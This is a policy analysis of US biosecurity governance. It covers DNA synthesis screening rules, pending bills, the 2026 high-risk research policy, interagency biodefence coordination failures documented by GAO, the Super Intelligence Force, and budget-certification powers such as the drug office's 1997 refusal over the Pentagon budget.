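A hypothetical supplier has sales of $10 million a year and keeps 20% of that as profit. Certification and screening would cost it $300,000 a year, and it would lose all its federally funded customers if it refused.

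| Share of sales to federally funded customers | Profit lost by refusing | Cost of screening | Cheaper choice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $800,000 | $300,000 | Screen |
| 15% | $300,000 | $300,000 | Equal |
| 10% | $200,000 | $300,000 | Refuse |
| 0% | $0 | $300,000 | Refuse |

Grant conditions therefore work best on the suppliers that depend most on universities, and many of those were screening already. More suppliers would screen if screening cost less or if private customers insisted on certification.

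Federal funding also gives the government no direct control over foreign suppliers that sell outside the US. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk. But Hopkins (2026) argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign companies may adopt American standards to keep American customers. She thinks this commercial pressure could spread screening without an international agreement, and recommends aligning US rules with international technical standards.

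A later administration can also revise the policy. The White House called for a review at least every four years, but a new president would not have to wait for one. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Recommendations to OSTP for Gene Synthesis Screening Framework* (2025) warned of "policy whiplash between administrations", which suppliers have already experienced since 2024. Companies that expect the rules to change have less reason to invest in meeting them.

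### Supporters and critics

Experts who spoke to *Science* mostly welcomed NSTM-6. Endy called the change from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it would make DNA harder to misuse. But he thought some important wording was vague and expected a heavy workload for institutions' biosafety officers. He hoped suppliers would respond by screening all their customers.

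Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considered screening necessary but only one of many tools. She wanted more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in any pandemic, natural or deliberate. Screening and preparedness mostly draw on different budgets, so a government would rarely have to choose between them. Still, her point is a good reason not to treat a new screening rule as an adequate answer to a finding about AI.

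In *Competitive Compliance*, Hovde, Weathers and Franz (2026) cite a UK analysis that found about £3.50 in security benefits for every £1 spent on screening, and they expect a broadly similar result in the United States. This ratio is uncertain because it depends on the chance of an attack, for which the evidence is poor. A safer conclusion is that screening could be worthwhile even if it very rarely prevented a serious attack, because it costs little compared with the damage such an attack would cause.

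Some people suspect established companies of wanting regulation to burden smaller rivals. Hopkins lists this risk, called regulatory capture, among the main policy challenges. Gammack has an interest in the outcome, since his company would benefit if competitors had to bear the same costs. But he also says openly that suppliers who skip screening can win orders from those who do it, and this supports his argument, because a voluntary system that loses careful companies business will tend to weaken. Hovde and colleagues argue that uniform standards are the best protection against capture. Free screening software would also help smaller firms, provided NIST can verify it.

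*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026), written for the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio, sets goals that could be used to judge whether the rules are succeeding. The goals are for more than 80% of suppliers to screen both orders and customers by 2030, for 90% to identify worrying sequences correctly in realistic tests, and for DNA to stay cheap and easy for legitimate customers to buy. NIST's tests could supply some of these figures, but only for suppliers that seek certification, so measuring the whole market would also require counting the suppliers that don't.

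### Two bills to cover the whole market

Congress can regulate suppliers directly, whoever their customers are. Senator Tom Cotton, a Republican, introduced the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act (S. 3741) on January 29, 2026, and Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, co-sponsored it. The bill would direct the commerce secretary to require DNA suppliers to screen orders and customers. It would also create a place at NIST to test biosecurity tools and order a review of the government's existing biosecurity powers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. The executive branch would then have to start filling any gaps the review found, as far as current law allowed.

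The bill would apply to every supplier selling to US customers and check them through audits and adversarial tests, according to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*. Violators could face civil penalties of up to $500,000 for individuals and $750,000 for organisations, according to the bill text quoted by the blogger Fleetwood in *Congress Introduces Bill to Federally Control DNA Used to Create Pandemic Pathogens*. Fleetwood objects that the government would gain permanent control over genetic material that scientists also need for vaccines. Supporters would answer that suppliers already check such orders and still fill the legitimate ones. But delays matter in an epidemic, so the regulations would need a fast route for urgent research.

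A fine could make screening worthwhile for the hypothetical supplier with no federally funded customers, which now saves $300,000 a year by not screening. If it risked a single $750,000 fine each year, it would gain by screening once the chance of being caught rose above 40%. Repeated fines or lost customers would lower that threshold. The bill's audits matter as much as its penalties because they affect the chance of being caught.

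H.R. 10197, introduced in the House on August 31, 2026, has the stated purpose of improving the security of DNA and RNA synthesis "in interstate and foreign commerce", according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026). That wording suggests the bill relies on Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce, which covers private sales, whereas NSTM-6 relies on the government's power to set conditions on its own funding. ChinaTalk mentions a House bill from Republican August Pfluger and Democrat Chrissy Houlahan that it calls narrower than the Senate's. This may be H.R. 10197, but ChinaTalk doesn't give a bill number.

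Both bills went to committee, S. 3741 to Senate Commerce and H.R. 10197 to House Energy and Commerce. On November 12, 2026, the Nuclear Threat Initiative was still urging the sponsors to combine them. It wanted the combined bill to require the Commerce Department to issue binding rules within a year and review them every two years, and to have NIST test screeners against sequences designed by AI. It hoped the bill would pass early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Bills that have not passed by then lapse, so the sponsors would have to introduce the combined bill in the new Congress.

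California's Assembly Bill 1864 would impose similar requirements within the state, possibly before the federal government acts. Gammack credits California for acting but argues that a patchwork of state rules would be hard to administer. Such a patchwork might also persuade companies to press Congress harder for a single national rule.

A law would not solve NIST's problem unless Congress also provided the money, but it would probably outlast an executive policy and so give suppliers more reason to invest. Americans for Responsible Innovation also wanted Congress to write a process for regular updates into the law, so that officials could respond to new technology without asking for a new law.

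### The July 2026 policy on high-risk research

The administration used federal funding in the same way when it issued a policy on high-risk life sciences research in July 2026. The policy prohibits certain "dangerous gain-of-function" research, broadly experiments that could make a pathogen more harmful, and restricts work with some foreign partners. Jay Bhattacharya, the director of NIH, wrote that some research was too risky to pursue. He added that risks had to be monitored across biomedical research, and that researchers, institutions and funders would be accountable for reporting them. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) quotes his article.

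The penalties resemble those in NSTM-6 and include loss of funding, up to five years of ineligibility and possible liability under the False Claims Act, according to Butler Snow's *New federal policy prohibits certain gain of function research*. The policy binds researchers, their institutions and the agencies that fund them. Institutions must check all their proposed and current life sciences research against the criteria, including work that nobody had considered risky.

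The July policy is much harder to comply with than a purchasing rule. An auditor can check an invoice to see whether a laboratory bought its DNA from a certified supplier. Under the July policy, an institution has to predict what an experiment might produce, and reasonable scientists will disagree. Some institutions will probably abandon harmless projects because a wrong answer carries a five-year ban. Others may approve doubtful ones because the criteria leave room for argument. Funding conditions suit requirements that outsiders can verify, so the government would do well to publish worked examples of how it will judge borderline research.

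### Applying the same lever to AI models

CAISI's agreements with frontier model developers are voluntary. A developer that declines faces no penalty comparable to the five-year funding ban that a university risks if it buys DNA from a supplier that the funding rules don't allow.

Grant conditions would not easily close that gap, because the largest AI companies raise most of their money from investors and customers, while a university biology department may depend on federal grants for most of its research. Federal contracts give the government some influence over AI companies, but the company that most needs testing might do little federal business. Similarly, the DNA suppliers with the least federally funded business have the least reason to screen orders.

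Biological design tools are a better fit for funding rules, because many of the universities and institutes that build them depend on research grants. An agency could require that any such tool built with its money be assessed before publication, and could enforce this with the penalties it already uses for DNA purchases. Officials could start from the July policy's provision for monitoring AI dangers. They would first have to define which tools the requirement covers, narrowly enough that ordinary protein research isn't delayed, and then pay someone to do the assessments.

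## Why coordination fails without legal authority or money

An agency can agree that a measure would protect the country and still decline to carry it out, because it would pay the whole cost and receive only part of the benefit. Suppose the Energy Department could have its laboratories assess new biological design tools before anyone publishes them, and that the work would cost the department 10 and be worth 40 to the country. Most of the benefit would go to hospitals, the armed forces and the public, and only 6 would help the department with its own mission.

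The country would gain 30 after costs, but the department would lose 4. Its officials could refuse without being selfish, because Congress gives them money for the department's own work, and whatever they spend on assessments leaves less for that work.

A coordinator could pay the department to act, or could make refusal costly. The table shows what the department would gain or lose.

| What the coordinator does | Result if the department acts | Result if it refuses | Likely choice |
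| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Makes a request | −4 | 0 | Refuse |
| Pays 5 towards the cost | +1 | 0 | Act |
| Threatens a budget cut of 6 that is certain to follow | −4 | −6 | Act |
| Threatens the same cut, with a 50% chance of carrying it out | −4 | −3 | Refuse |

The threat works only if the department thinks it has more than a two-in-three chance of losing the money. A coordinator with unclear powers will rarely convince the department of that.

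Other agencies could also pay the Energy Department for the assessments. If the assessments were worth 12 to the mission of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), it could pay 5 and still gain 7. But if they were worth just as much to the Defense Department, each department would have a reason to wait for the other to pay.

A better risk assessment would solve only part of this problem. It might persuade agencies that the national benefit was 40 rather than the 8 they had estimated, which matters because a measure worth 8 would not justify a cost of 10. But the Energy Department would still receive only 6.

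### Limits on pooling money

Congress puts federal money into separate accounts, each with its own purpose, amount and time limit. An agency can move money from one account to another only if a statute allows it. Some departments have this power, but usually only up to a cap and between their own accounts. They have more freedom to shift money between projects within an account, but the congressional committees that control spending expect notice of large changes and often insist on approving them.

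The Economy Act of 1932 lets one agency pay another for work. The buyer must pay the actual cost of what it orders, and it can order only what its own funds could lawfully have paid for. In the illustration, HHS would have to order a defined part of the Energy Department's work, such as assessments of the tools most relevant to vaccines, and pay for that part in full. It could not just send the department 5 as encouragement. This arrangement suits two agencies that know what they want from each other, but it is a poor way to build a common fund that a committee can spend on needs it has not yet identified.

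For decades, Congress's annual spending laws have also barred agencies from jointly financing interagency committees and similar groups unless a statute specifically permits it. Without that permission, a committee's members cannot split the cost of a paid secretariat, even if they all want one.

Agencies can lend staff to a coordinating body, but federal auditors generally treat a free loan of an employee as an improper addition to the borrower's budget unless the work relates to the lender's own functions or the cost is negligible. Biodefence work will often qualify for an exception, but the lending agency must still pay the employee's salary and do without them.

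Without these rules, an administration could pay for a programme that Congress had rejected by collecting small sums from friendly agencies. Officials who knowingly spend more than Congress has provided can face criminal penalties, so agency lawyers tend to be cautious. A coordinator who needs shared money can ask Congress for an appropriation or an exemption, but Congress can refuse, and the process usually takes at least one annual budget cycle.

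### The 2018 National Biodefense Strategy

The US government tried to coordinate biodefence across agencies without giving the coordinator control of their money. In December 2016 Congress told the departments of Defense, Health and Human Services, Homeland Security and Agriculture to write a joint strategy. The White House issued it on September 18, 2018, with a presidential memorandum, NSPM-14, that assigned the work of carrying it out. The strategy covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and attacks, and listed more than 240 activities. It came before modern chatbots, but it involved most of the agencies that would now have to act on a finding about AI.

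GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) describes two bodies that NSPM-14 created. The HHS secretary chaired the Biodefense Steering Committee, whose other members were the attorney general, the administrator of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), and the secretaries of State, Defense, Agriculture, Homeland Security and Veterans Affairs. The Biodefense Coordination Team, based at HHS, did the staff work. Its members came from more than a dozen departments and agencies, including Commerce, Energy and the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

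The two bodies were supposed to use information from agencies to shape budget requests. Each agency would list all its biodefence programmes and what it spent on them. The coordination team would check the lists for gaps and duplication. Senior officials and the White House would then agree on joint guidance, which agencies would consider when they wrote their next budgets. If the committee could not agree, it could refer the dispute to the National Security Council, the White House body that coordinates security policy.

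The HHS secretary therefore chaired a committee of equals. He could ask the defence secretary to pay for something, but could only refer the matter upwards if the defence secretary refused. Agencies had to consider the joint guidance, but NSPM-14 specified no consequence if they then spent their money on something else.

### What GAO found in 2020

GAO examined the first year and a half. Its auditors compared the strategy, the memorandum and the agencies' documents with GAO's standards for national strategies and for work between agencies. They also held two rounds of interviews with officials at the eight agencies on the steering committee, asking some questions in a fixed form so that they could count the answers. They spoke to the president's budget office but could not directly interview the experts at the National Security Council. This left a gap in the evidence, because disputes between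 agencies were supposed to go to the Council.

Officials at six agencies called the process for finding gaps somewhat well designed, and officials at the other two called it very well designed. Some said they had never before had a place like it to discuss gaps and responsibilities. But officials at all eight said it was too early to know whether the process would work.

The first difficulty was collecting the data. Four agencies had no separate budget line for biodefence and struggled to work out what they spent on it. One had nobody working full-time on the exercise, so its staff fitted it around their normal duties. Another had asked policy managers for budget figures they were not qualified to produce, and had to bring in its finance staff. A government shutdown and faults in the budget software made the work harder. Some officials worried that the government would treat incomplete figures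 from the first year as a baseline.

The agencies had not agreed on how to analyse the figures either. NSPM-14 required the team to look for "gaps", "shortfalls" and "redundancies" but did not define them. When GAO asked how the analysis would work, HHS gave a general outline much like the memorandum's. Officials at four agencies did not know how the team would use their information to set priorities. The exercise also had no consistent way to count non-federal resources such as hospitals and state laboratories, although any response to an outbreak would depend on them.

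Officials at four agencies were reluctant to redirect resources from their core missions to needs the whole group had identified. Officials at four agencies said the steering committee had no authority to decide how agencies spent their money or ranked their programmes. Officials at only one of the eight agencies thought the two bodies were well placed to assign new responsibilities when they found a gap. When GAO asked HHS how the group would reach decisions, HHS pointed to the existing White House process, but neither that process nor NSPM-14 set out any steps for moving resources between agencies.

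The coordination team also struggled to get money and staff. HHS asked Congress for $5 million for 2020 to administer the strategy, and Congress did not provide it. Officials at five agencies said the team needed staff on loan from its members to succeed, but some agencies could not spare anyone full-time.

These findings come from an early stage and cannot show that the strategy would have failed. The budget office said the 2022 budget would be the first in which agencies took account of the joint guidance, so GAO had no completed cycle to examine. Officials were describing what they expected to go wrong. But those officials would have had to give up the money, so their reluctance is good evidence of how their agencies would have responded.

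### What became of the recommendations

GAO made four recommendations to the HHS secretary, who accepted them all. Veterans Affairs, the State Department and the EPA also commented on the draft, noting that the two bodies have limited power to direct anyone and that it is hard to get so many members to agree. The web page for GAO's *National Biodefense Strategy* (2020) records later developments.

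| What GAO asked the coordination team to do | Status |
| --- | --- |
| Plan how to help agencies adapt to working together and learn from early mistakes | Closed as no longer valid |
| Document how it would analyse the data, including resources outside the federal government | Closed as no longer valid |
| Plan how to staff and fund its work | Closed as no longer valid |
| Document who makes and enforces decisions that cross agency lines | Closed as implemented |

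HHS satisfied the recommendation on decision-making in August 2020, almost two years after the strategy came out. The coordination team adopted a procedure for all its members to propose priorities, discuss them and take a weighted vote. Charters set out each group's role, with the steering committee reviewing and approving the results. This was progress, since officials had not known how the team would make decisions. But a vote would not make a reluctant agency pay. In the illustration, seven agencies could vote for the Energy Department to do the assessments, and the department would still lose 4 by doing them.

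The other three recommendations lapsed because the coordination team did. In October 2022 the Biden administration issued a new National Biodefense Strategy and a memorandum, NSM-15, which moved the lead from HHS to the White House. According to GAO, nobody took over the coordination team's responsibilities. HHS told the auditors in 2024 that it no longer had the authority to act on the recommendations. It had also said that a staffing plan for the old team was unnecessary because the new process, shaped by the team's experience, would need fewer resources to collect data. That may be right, but HHS's own surveys in 2019 and 2020 had found that many agencies felt they had too few staff for the work.

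Moving the lead to the White House dealt with one weakness of the 2018 arrangement, because an official who speaks for the president is harder to ignore than the head of another department. But a new president can replace or dismiss a White House team.

The new strategy also left older problems unsolved. GAO's *Biodefense* (2023) summarises more than a decade of the office's work and reports that, by March of that year, agencies had not carried out 21 of its 29 biodefence recommendations. The total covers very different kinds of problem, so it does little to explain why agencies had not acted. In one more useful example, agencies ran joint exercises to prepare for biological attacks but had no shared process for tracking the results, so one agency could keep discovering a weakness that another already knew about.

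The other example is the National Biosurveillance Integration Center, an office in Homeland Security that is supposed to combine information about outbreaks from across the government. In 2015 GAO found that the center had limited access to other agencies' data. An agency that shares data does the work and takes on the risk of a leak, while others get most of the benefit. GAO suggested that Congress could give the center more authority or give its job to another agency.

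### The White House, 2022 to 2026

Congress created the Office of Pandemic Preparedness and Response Policy (OPPR) in December 2022, two months after the new strategy. The office was to advise the president on biological threats and coordinate the government's preparations. Because it was established by statute, a president could not abolish it alone.

Three former officials told The Philadelphia Inquirer anonymously that as many as 30 people at the White House worked on biological security by the end of Biden's term. Two of them had worked for both Biden and Trump. They and a fourth former official said the team shrank quickly after Trump returned in January 2025. Three of the officials said that at times nobody at the White House worked only on biosecurity.

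The White House removed all of OPPR's staff. According to two of the former officials, it also closed the National Security Council's health security unit. The people who handled biosecurity afterwards included a part-time worker from RAND, two CIA employees with little background in the subject and an Air Force doctor, the former officials said. Reorganisations also broke up groups that dealt with biological threats at Homeland Security and in the office of the Director of National Intelligence.

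Unnamed former officials may have personal or political reasons to criticise the people who replaced them, and outsiders cannot check what they say about their successors' expertise. Their accounts agree, however, and one critic, Paul Friedrichs, spoke openly. Friedrichs, a retired Air Force general who led OPPR under Biden, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the cuts had "unquestionably" left the country less prepared. He was defending his old office, but he was also in a good position to know what it had done.

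A White House official called the administration's commitment to dealing with AI and biological risks "clear and ongoing" and said the administration had been developing policy for more than a year. The official also said Biden's staff had produced an inadequate screening policy despite their numbers. That is a fair point, since a large team does not guarantee a good policy, but the official did not answer the newspaper's questions about the staffing changes.

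The White House restaffed OPPR in the spring of 2026, as Ebola spread in Africa. The statute had not kept the office staffed, but it may have made the revival easier because the office still existed in law. An office revived to deal with a natural outbreak may have little time for AI. In August, Politico reported a separate White House initiative on biological risks, involving its cybersecurity office and a senior HHS official, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer. The initiative would at least bring together people who understand AI models and people who understand disease.

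In early September 2026, the Atlantic Council's *How the White House can get ahead of the next biological threat* called on Trump to restore the White House's capacity and update the national strategies. A month later, he announced a new group to cover a much wider subject.

### Whether the Super Intelligence Force covers biology

The Super Intelligence Force covers biology, although the White House has described the Force's role only in outline. At its first official meeting, on October 15, 2026, the Force included biosecurity in the report it wants from the president's science advisers. In his earlier announcement, quoted in RTTNews' *Trump Announces Task Force To Oversee AI Policy* (2026), Trump spoke of keeping America ahead in "Super Intelligence", his preferred name for AI, and did not mention biological weapons.

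Politico obtained the Force's charter before the White House had published any details. The charter singles out biosecurity and threats to the water supply as areas of risk and lists HHS and the NSA among the members, according to N1's *Trump formirao posebne "Snage za superinteligenciju"*. Membership gives HHS a formal role that it lacks in the model review process Trump set up in June, but does not guarantee it influence.

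The Super Intelligence Force's powers are much less clear than its subject. The White House had not released official details of them when the Force began, according to UA.News' *Trump announces creation of Super Intelligence Force in US*. Accounts of its charter describe a group that studies problems and makes recommendations. It may study whether Congress should require AI laboratories to report security breaches and attempts to bypass their models' safeguards, which suggests that the Force cannot impose that requirement itself.

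*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes how the leaders have divided the work. Emil Michael, the defence under secretary, will build a system for laboratories to warn the government about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (ways of making a model ignore its safeguards). If the warnings covered attempts to get biological help, they could give intelligence analysts some of the evidence on intent that they lack. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, will help run a group on the voluntary accord that AI companies signed with Trump in September.

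The leaders also told companies that late reporting and a failure to take responsibility "will not be tolerated". The Force has no known penalty of its own, but among its members, the Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive consumers and the Justice Department can prosecute crimes. NDTV's *Trump's AI Task Force To Commission Report On Technology's Risks* reports that the Force plans a committee to coordinate them. The Justice Department has set up its own task force, which includes the FBI, as the main point of contact, according to The National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. A company therefore has good reason to worry if it breaks an existing law, but reporting a biological risk late may not break any.

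Trump's backing gives the Force more influence over agencies. According to Hindustan Times, its charter makes Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth members, and agency heads will not want to refuse them. But there is no public sign that the Force can move money between agencies or reject a budget, and none of its four leaders runs the president's budget office. The first meeting did not cover new laws or rules.

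The timetable makes it even harder for the Force to influence spending. Its 120-day term began when it adopted its charter and would end on February 12, 2027, Gold reported. The president's 2028 budget is due to Congress by law by February 1, the first Monday of the month. Presidents often miss that date, but most of the budget will have been written by then. If the Force waits until the end of its term to recommend spending on biosecurity, agencies may not request the money until the 2029 budget. Someone will need to be there to argue for it, and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, can extend the Force's term or pass its work to another part of the government.

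Under a similar deadline in the 2018 strategy, agencies had 120 days to complete their measures of progress and agree on who would do what. A year after that deadline, the National Security Council's staff had still not approved them.

### When informal coordination works

Informal coordination can succeed, for example when the president takes a steady interest. In the illustration, suppose that the president asks about biological design tools every month, and the energy secretary values the president's good opinion at 5. Acting would then be worth 11 to the department, 6 for its mission and 5 for the secretary's standing, against a cost of 10. The department would probably act, even though no law has changed. If the president lost interest and the 5 fell to 2, acting would be worth only 8, and the department would probably stop.

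Trust between agencies can have the same effect. The Energy Department might accept a loss of 4 this year if it expects HHS to return the favour next year with something worth 12 to it. This is worthwhile if the department thinks the chance of HHS doing so is better than one in three. Officials may be almost sure of colleagues they have worked with for years but not of those they met last month, which is one reason staff turnover does so much damage. Officials at two agencies told GAO that turnover at the National Security Council had caused a "lapse in momentum" in carrying out the 2018 strategy.

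Operation Warp Speed, which sped up the development of COVID-19 vaccines in 2020, is probably the best recent example of what agencies can do together without a new law. HHS and the Defense Department ran it jointly. HHS had vaccine experts, and Defense had people who could write large contracts quickly and move supplies. Both departments knew that President Trump wanted vaccines as soon as possible.

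But Congress had also provided billions of dollars in emergency funding. Vaccines were central to HHS's mission, so it had both the legal authority and a strong reason to pay for them. Defense officials awarded many of the contracts for HHS under agreements between the departments. The partnership did not have to persuade an agency to spend its own money for another's benefit. It is therefore good evidence that agencies can cooperate without a coordinator who commands them, but much weaker evidence that they can do so without money.

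It also took place during an emergency that everyone could see. Work on AI and biology is mostly preventive, so if it succeeds, there is no emergency. A president will find it easier to keep asking about a disease that is killing people than about software tests.

Smaller tasks need less legal authority and money. CAISI has completed more than 40 model evaluations on a small budget, without the power to compel companies or other agencies to help. An agency that lends it an expert for a few days loses little and may learn something useful about the models. In the illustration's terms, the agency might lose 1 and gain 2. Informal coordination should work well for this kind of help, and a legal mandate might only add paperwork.

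Formal power can make cooperation worse, because agencies will be less candid about duplicated programmes if they expect the coordinator to cut them. The 2018 process asked agencies for detailed lists of their activities, partly to identify redundancies, so they had some reason to leave things out. GAO did not report that any agency had done so, and said they had approached the work in good faith. A coordinator who could cancel programmes might have received worse data.

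GAO may also have underrated informal arrangements, because it looked for documented procedures and clear assignments of responsibility. It would have counted a missing document as a weakness even if officials had been settling their differences by telephone. But the officials said they did not know how the group would decide anything. If an informal system had been working well, at least some of them should have been able to describe it.

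### Lack of authority, staff, expertise or will

Coordination failures with different causes can look alike from outside. A missed deadline may mean that nobody could give the necessary order, nobody was available to do the work, the people available did not know how, or the president did not much care. The table sorts some of the failures by their most likely cause, though several have more than one.

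| Failure | What was mainly missing | Would more legal authority have helped? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agencies were reluctant to move money to shared needs | Authority over budgets, or money to pay the agencies | Yes |
| The biosurveillance centre could not get enough data | Authority to demand it | Probably |
| Some agencies lent no full-time staff to the coordination team | Staff and money | Partly, because an order would not have paid for replacements |
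| The team had no clear method for analysing its data | Expertise and preparation | Little, because NSPM-14 already let it set its own procedures |
| The White House took more than a year to approve measures of progress | Attention and stable staff | No, because the White House already had the power |
| OPPR had no staff in 2025 | Political will | Little, because the office already had a statute |

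The lack of authority was clearest when an agency had to give up something of its own. The longer record supports this, because the problem outlasted a change of president and so was probably not caused by one president's lack of interest. GAO had been reporting weak leadership and coordination in biodefence since 2009, and had called since 2011 for permanent leaders with enough authority and resources.

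After January 2025, Trump could direct the agencies and ordered a new DNA screening policy due by August 2025, but it came 15 months late. The former officials' accounts suggest that there were too few qualified people to write it, while the White House says it was working to improve on a weak policy. Both explanations may be true, but neither involves a lack of authority, so a statute giving the White House more power over agencies would probably not have produced the policy sooner.

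Lack of staff and lack of will are harder to tell apart, because a president who does not value a subject will not hire people to work on it. One way to separate them is to see whether the White House can fill OPPR with experienced people within a few months once a president takes an interest again. If it can, will was the main obstacle. If the experts have taken other jobs and do not want to come back, the government has lost expertise that it cannot quickly replace, even with the president's support. One former official told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the administration had "kneecapped" its own ability to make lasting policy.

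A coordinator with authority also needs expertise. If it could order the Energy Department to spend 10 on assessing design tools, someone would still have to judge whether the work was really worth 40 to the country. If it were worth only 8, the order would waste money, and the department would be right to refuse. That judgement costs far less than most of the measures it would guide. In 2020 HHS wanted $5 million to administer a strategy with more than 240 activities, and BARDA now spends that much about every day on developing and buying countermeasures.

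## Coordinators who can review or block agency budgets

The biodefense steering committee could ask its members for money but could not rule on their budgets. Congress has given three other US coordinators more power. The director of the Office of National Drug Control Policy (ONDCP), a White House body, certifies agencies' planned spending on drug control. The National Cyber Director reviews their planned spending on cybersecurity, and the Director of National Intelligence decides what goes into the national intelligence budget before it reaches the president.

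These coordinators all have to work within the yearly budget cycle. In early summer, an agency sends a budget request to its department. In the autumn, the department sends its request to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, which replies with its decisions in late November. The president's proposal goes to Congress in February, and the fiscal year begins in October. A coordinator who sees the figures in June can change them fairly easily because no department head has defended them yet.

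### What the law gives each office

The U.S. Code's *Appointment and duties of Director and Deputy Directors* requires each agency to send its drug budget request to the drug office when it sends the request to its own superiors. A director who finds the request inadequate must state in writing what funding and programmes would make it adequate, and the agency must include them in the version it sends to OMB. The director then checks that version and tells Congress whether it contains enough money. An agency that has changed its budget this way must also explain to Congress how the change affects its other work.

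The intelligence director has more power on paper. Under the U.S. Code, the director gives the intelligence agencies guidance, collects their proposals and determines the combined budget. The cyber director has much less power. The U.S. Code's *National Cyber Director* lets the director advise agency heads on whether their budgets fit the national cyber strategy, but does not change the agency heads' own authority.

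| | Drug office | National Cyber Director | Director of National Intelligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What does the office receive? | Every agency's drug budget request, including the drug-related share of mixed programmes | Relevant agencies' annual budget proposals | Proposals from intelligence agencies and their departments, and any other budget information the director requests |
| When? | Before OMB does, and again when the request goes to OMB | The law names no stage | Before the combined budget goes to the president |
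| What may it decide? | Whether the budget is adequate, and what would make it so | Whether to advise that the budget fits the strategy | The contents of the combined budget |
| What if an agency disagrees? | The agency must still include the director's figures. If it does not, the director refuses to certify the budget and tells Congress | The agency can ignore the advice | The department head's comments go to the president with the budget |
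| Who can overrule it? | OMB, the president and Congress | The agency head, in effect | The president and Congress |

### The Pentagon's drug budget, 1997

In the summer of 1997 the Defense Department planned to spend $809 million on drug control in fiscal year 1999, less than the $848 million it received for 1998, according to GAO's *Drug Control* (1999). On August 8 Barry McCaffrey, who led the Office of National Drug Control Policy, asked Defense Secretary William Cohen to include money for programmes in Mexico and the Andes. Defense replied that Congress had not yet passed the department's laws for 1998, and that the department lacked the legal authority for some of what McCaffrey wanted.

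In September McCaffrey asked for a specific sum. He wanted another $141 million, for a total of $950 million:

- $75 million to reduce coca growing in the Andes
- $30 million for the National Guard's drug work
- $24 million for the programme in Mexico
- $12 million for operations in the Caribbean

The two men met but did not agree, and on November 6 McCaffrey refused to certify the budget. Cohen answered the same day that the amounts were excessive. His department already planned to spend $12 million in Mexico and would struggle to spend more there. It could not expand its work in the Andes until Congress authorised it. McCaffrey repeated his refusal the next day and wrote to senior officials in the administration and Congress. Government Executive's *DoD, Drug Czar in Budget Spat* (1997) called the drug office's criticism of another agency unprecedented. One of McCaffrey's officials told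 the Los Angeles Times (*Drug Czar Attacks Pentagon's Effort in Fight*) that there was "nothing personal in this" and that the office wanted to make a point.

McCaffrey then appealed to OMB for the full $141 million. In mid-December Defense said it would support more spending, and by the end of the month it had settled with OMB on $883 million. The increase paid for parts of three of the four programmes. Defense also agreed to move $15 million of expected savings to the National Guard's work. In October 1998 Congress added emergency money that brought the total to $937 million, close to what McCaffrey had originally wanted.

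About half of the $141 million therefore came within two months of the refusal, and the refusal was probably a large part of the reason. Some of the money might have come anyway, because Defense had said in September that it might add to its drug budget before completing it. The later increase is weaker evidence that the refusal worked, because Congress was spending more on drug enforcement generally. The Customs Service, whose budget McCaffrey had certified, received $267 million of the emergency money, compared with $42 million for Defense.

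McCaffrey got part of what he wanted because he could take the dispute to OMB and the president, and they were willing to give it to him. The law required department heads to comply with the drug office's recommendations before they sent their budgets to OMB, but Defense did not comply and GAO reported no penalty. The provisions that created the office had also expired on September 30, five weeks before McCaffrey's refusal. Congress kept funding the office but did not renew its legal authority until October 1998.

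### One refusal in more than 20 years

Drug office officials told GAO that the office had refused to certify only that one budget between its creation in 1988 and 2011 (*Office of National Drug Control Policy*, 2011). They still considered this power important because it gave them leverage in negotiations. Refusals could be rare because agencies usually gave way in advance or because the office approved almost anything, and there is some evidence for both explanations in the 1999 budgets.

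In October 1997 the drug office drafted a letter refusing to certify the budget of HHS's Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration (SAMHSA). The draft called for at least $400 million more for drug treatment and $50 million more for prevention among young people. The two sides disagreed about how many people needed treatment but could not get it, and about the best way to pay for it. After two meetings HHS sent OMB an amended budget with about $192 million more for drug programmes, which SAMHSA officials called an unusual step and a significant concession. The drug office certified the budget about a week later.

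The drug office certified three other budgets without seeing complete versions, including the State Department's, which it considered only "minimally" adequate. Customs and the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) both asked for less in the autumn than in the summer, and the office still certified their budgets. According to its internal memos, a finding of adequacy was the collective opinion of its staff and managers, not a technical analysis.

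GAO followed four agencies' drug budgets for 1999 from the first request to the final law. The amounts are in millions of dollars.

| Stage | DEA | Customs | SAMHSA | Defense |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1998 budget | 1,200 | 606 | 1,320 | 848 |
| Summer request | 1,390 | 844 | 1,649 | None required |
| Autumn request | 1,309 | 773 | 1,438 | 809 |
| Amount certified | 1,309 | 773 | 1,630 | Refused |
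| President's proposal | 1,255 | 673 | 1,360 | 883 |
| Final amount | 1,299 | 956 | 1,481 | 937 |

OMB could still cut a budget that the drug office had certified. The president's proposal included $54 million less for DEA than the office had certified, $100 million less for Customs and $270 million less for SAMHSA. Only Defense, whose budget the office had not certified, got more in the president's proposal than it had requested in the autumn.

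SAMHSA ended up with a smaller proposal than the one it had made before its concession. OMB kept the extra money for expanding drug treatment, but it also cut SAMHSA's funding for substance abuse prevention and treatment to $75.6 million below the 1998 level and refused all increases for mental health programmes. The drug office may therefore have changed what some of the money was for without increasing the total. This could matter in biosecurity, where a coordinator might care more about getting a particular laboratory programme funded than about the total.

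By 2011, GAO had questioned six agencies with large drug budgets. Five said the process was at least somewhat effective at identifying priorities. But five also said the drug office's guidance was not the only influence on their priorities, in most cases because OMB or their own departments made the decisions. Six is too few to represent all the agencies involved.

### Moving money that Congress has already provided

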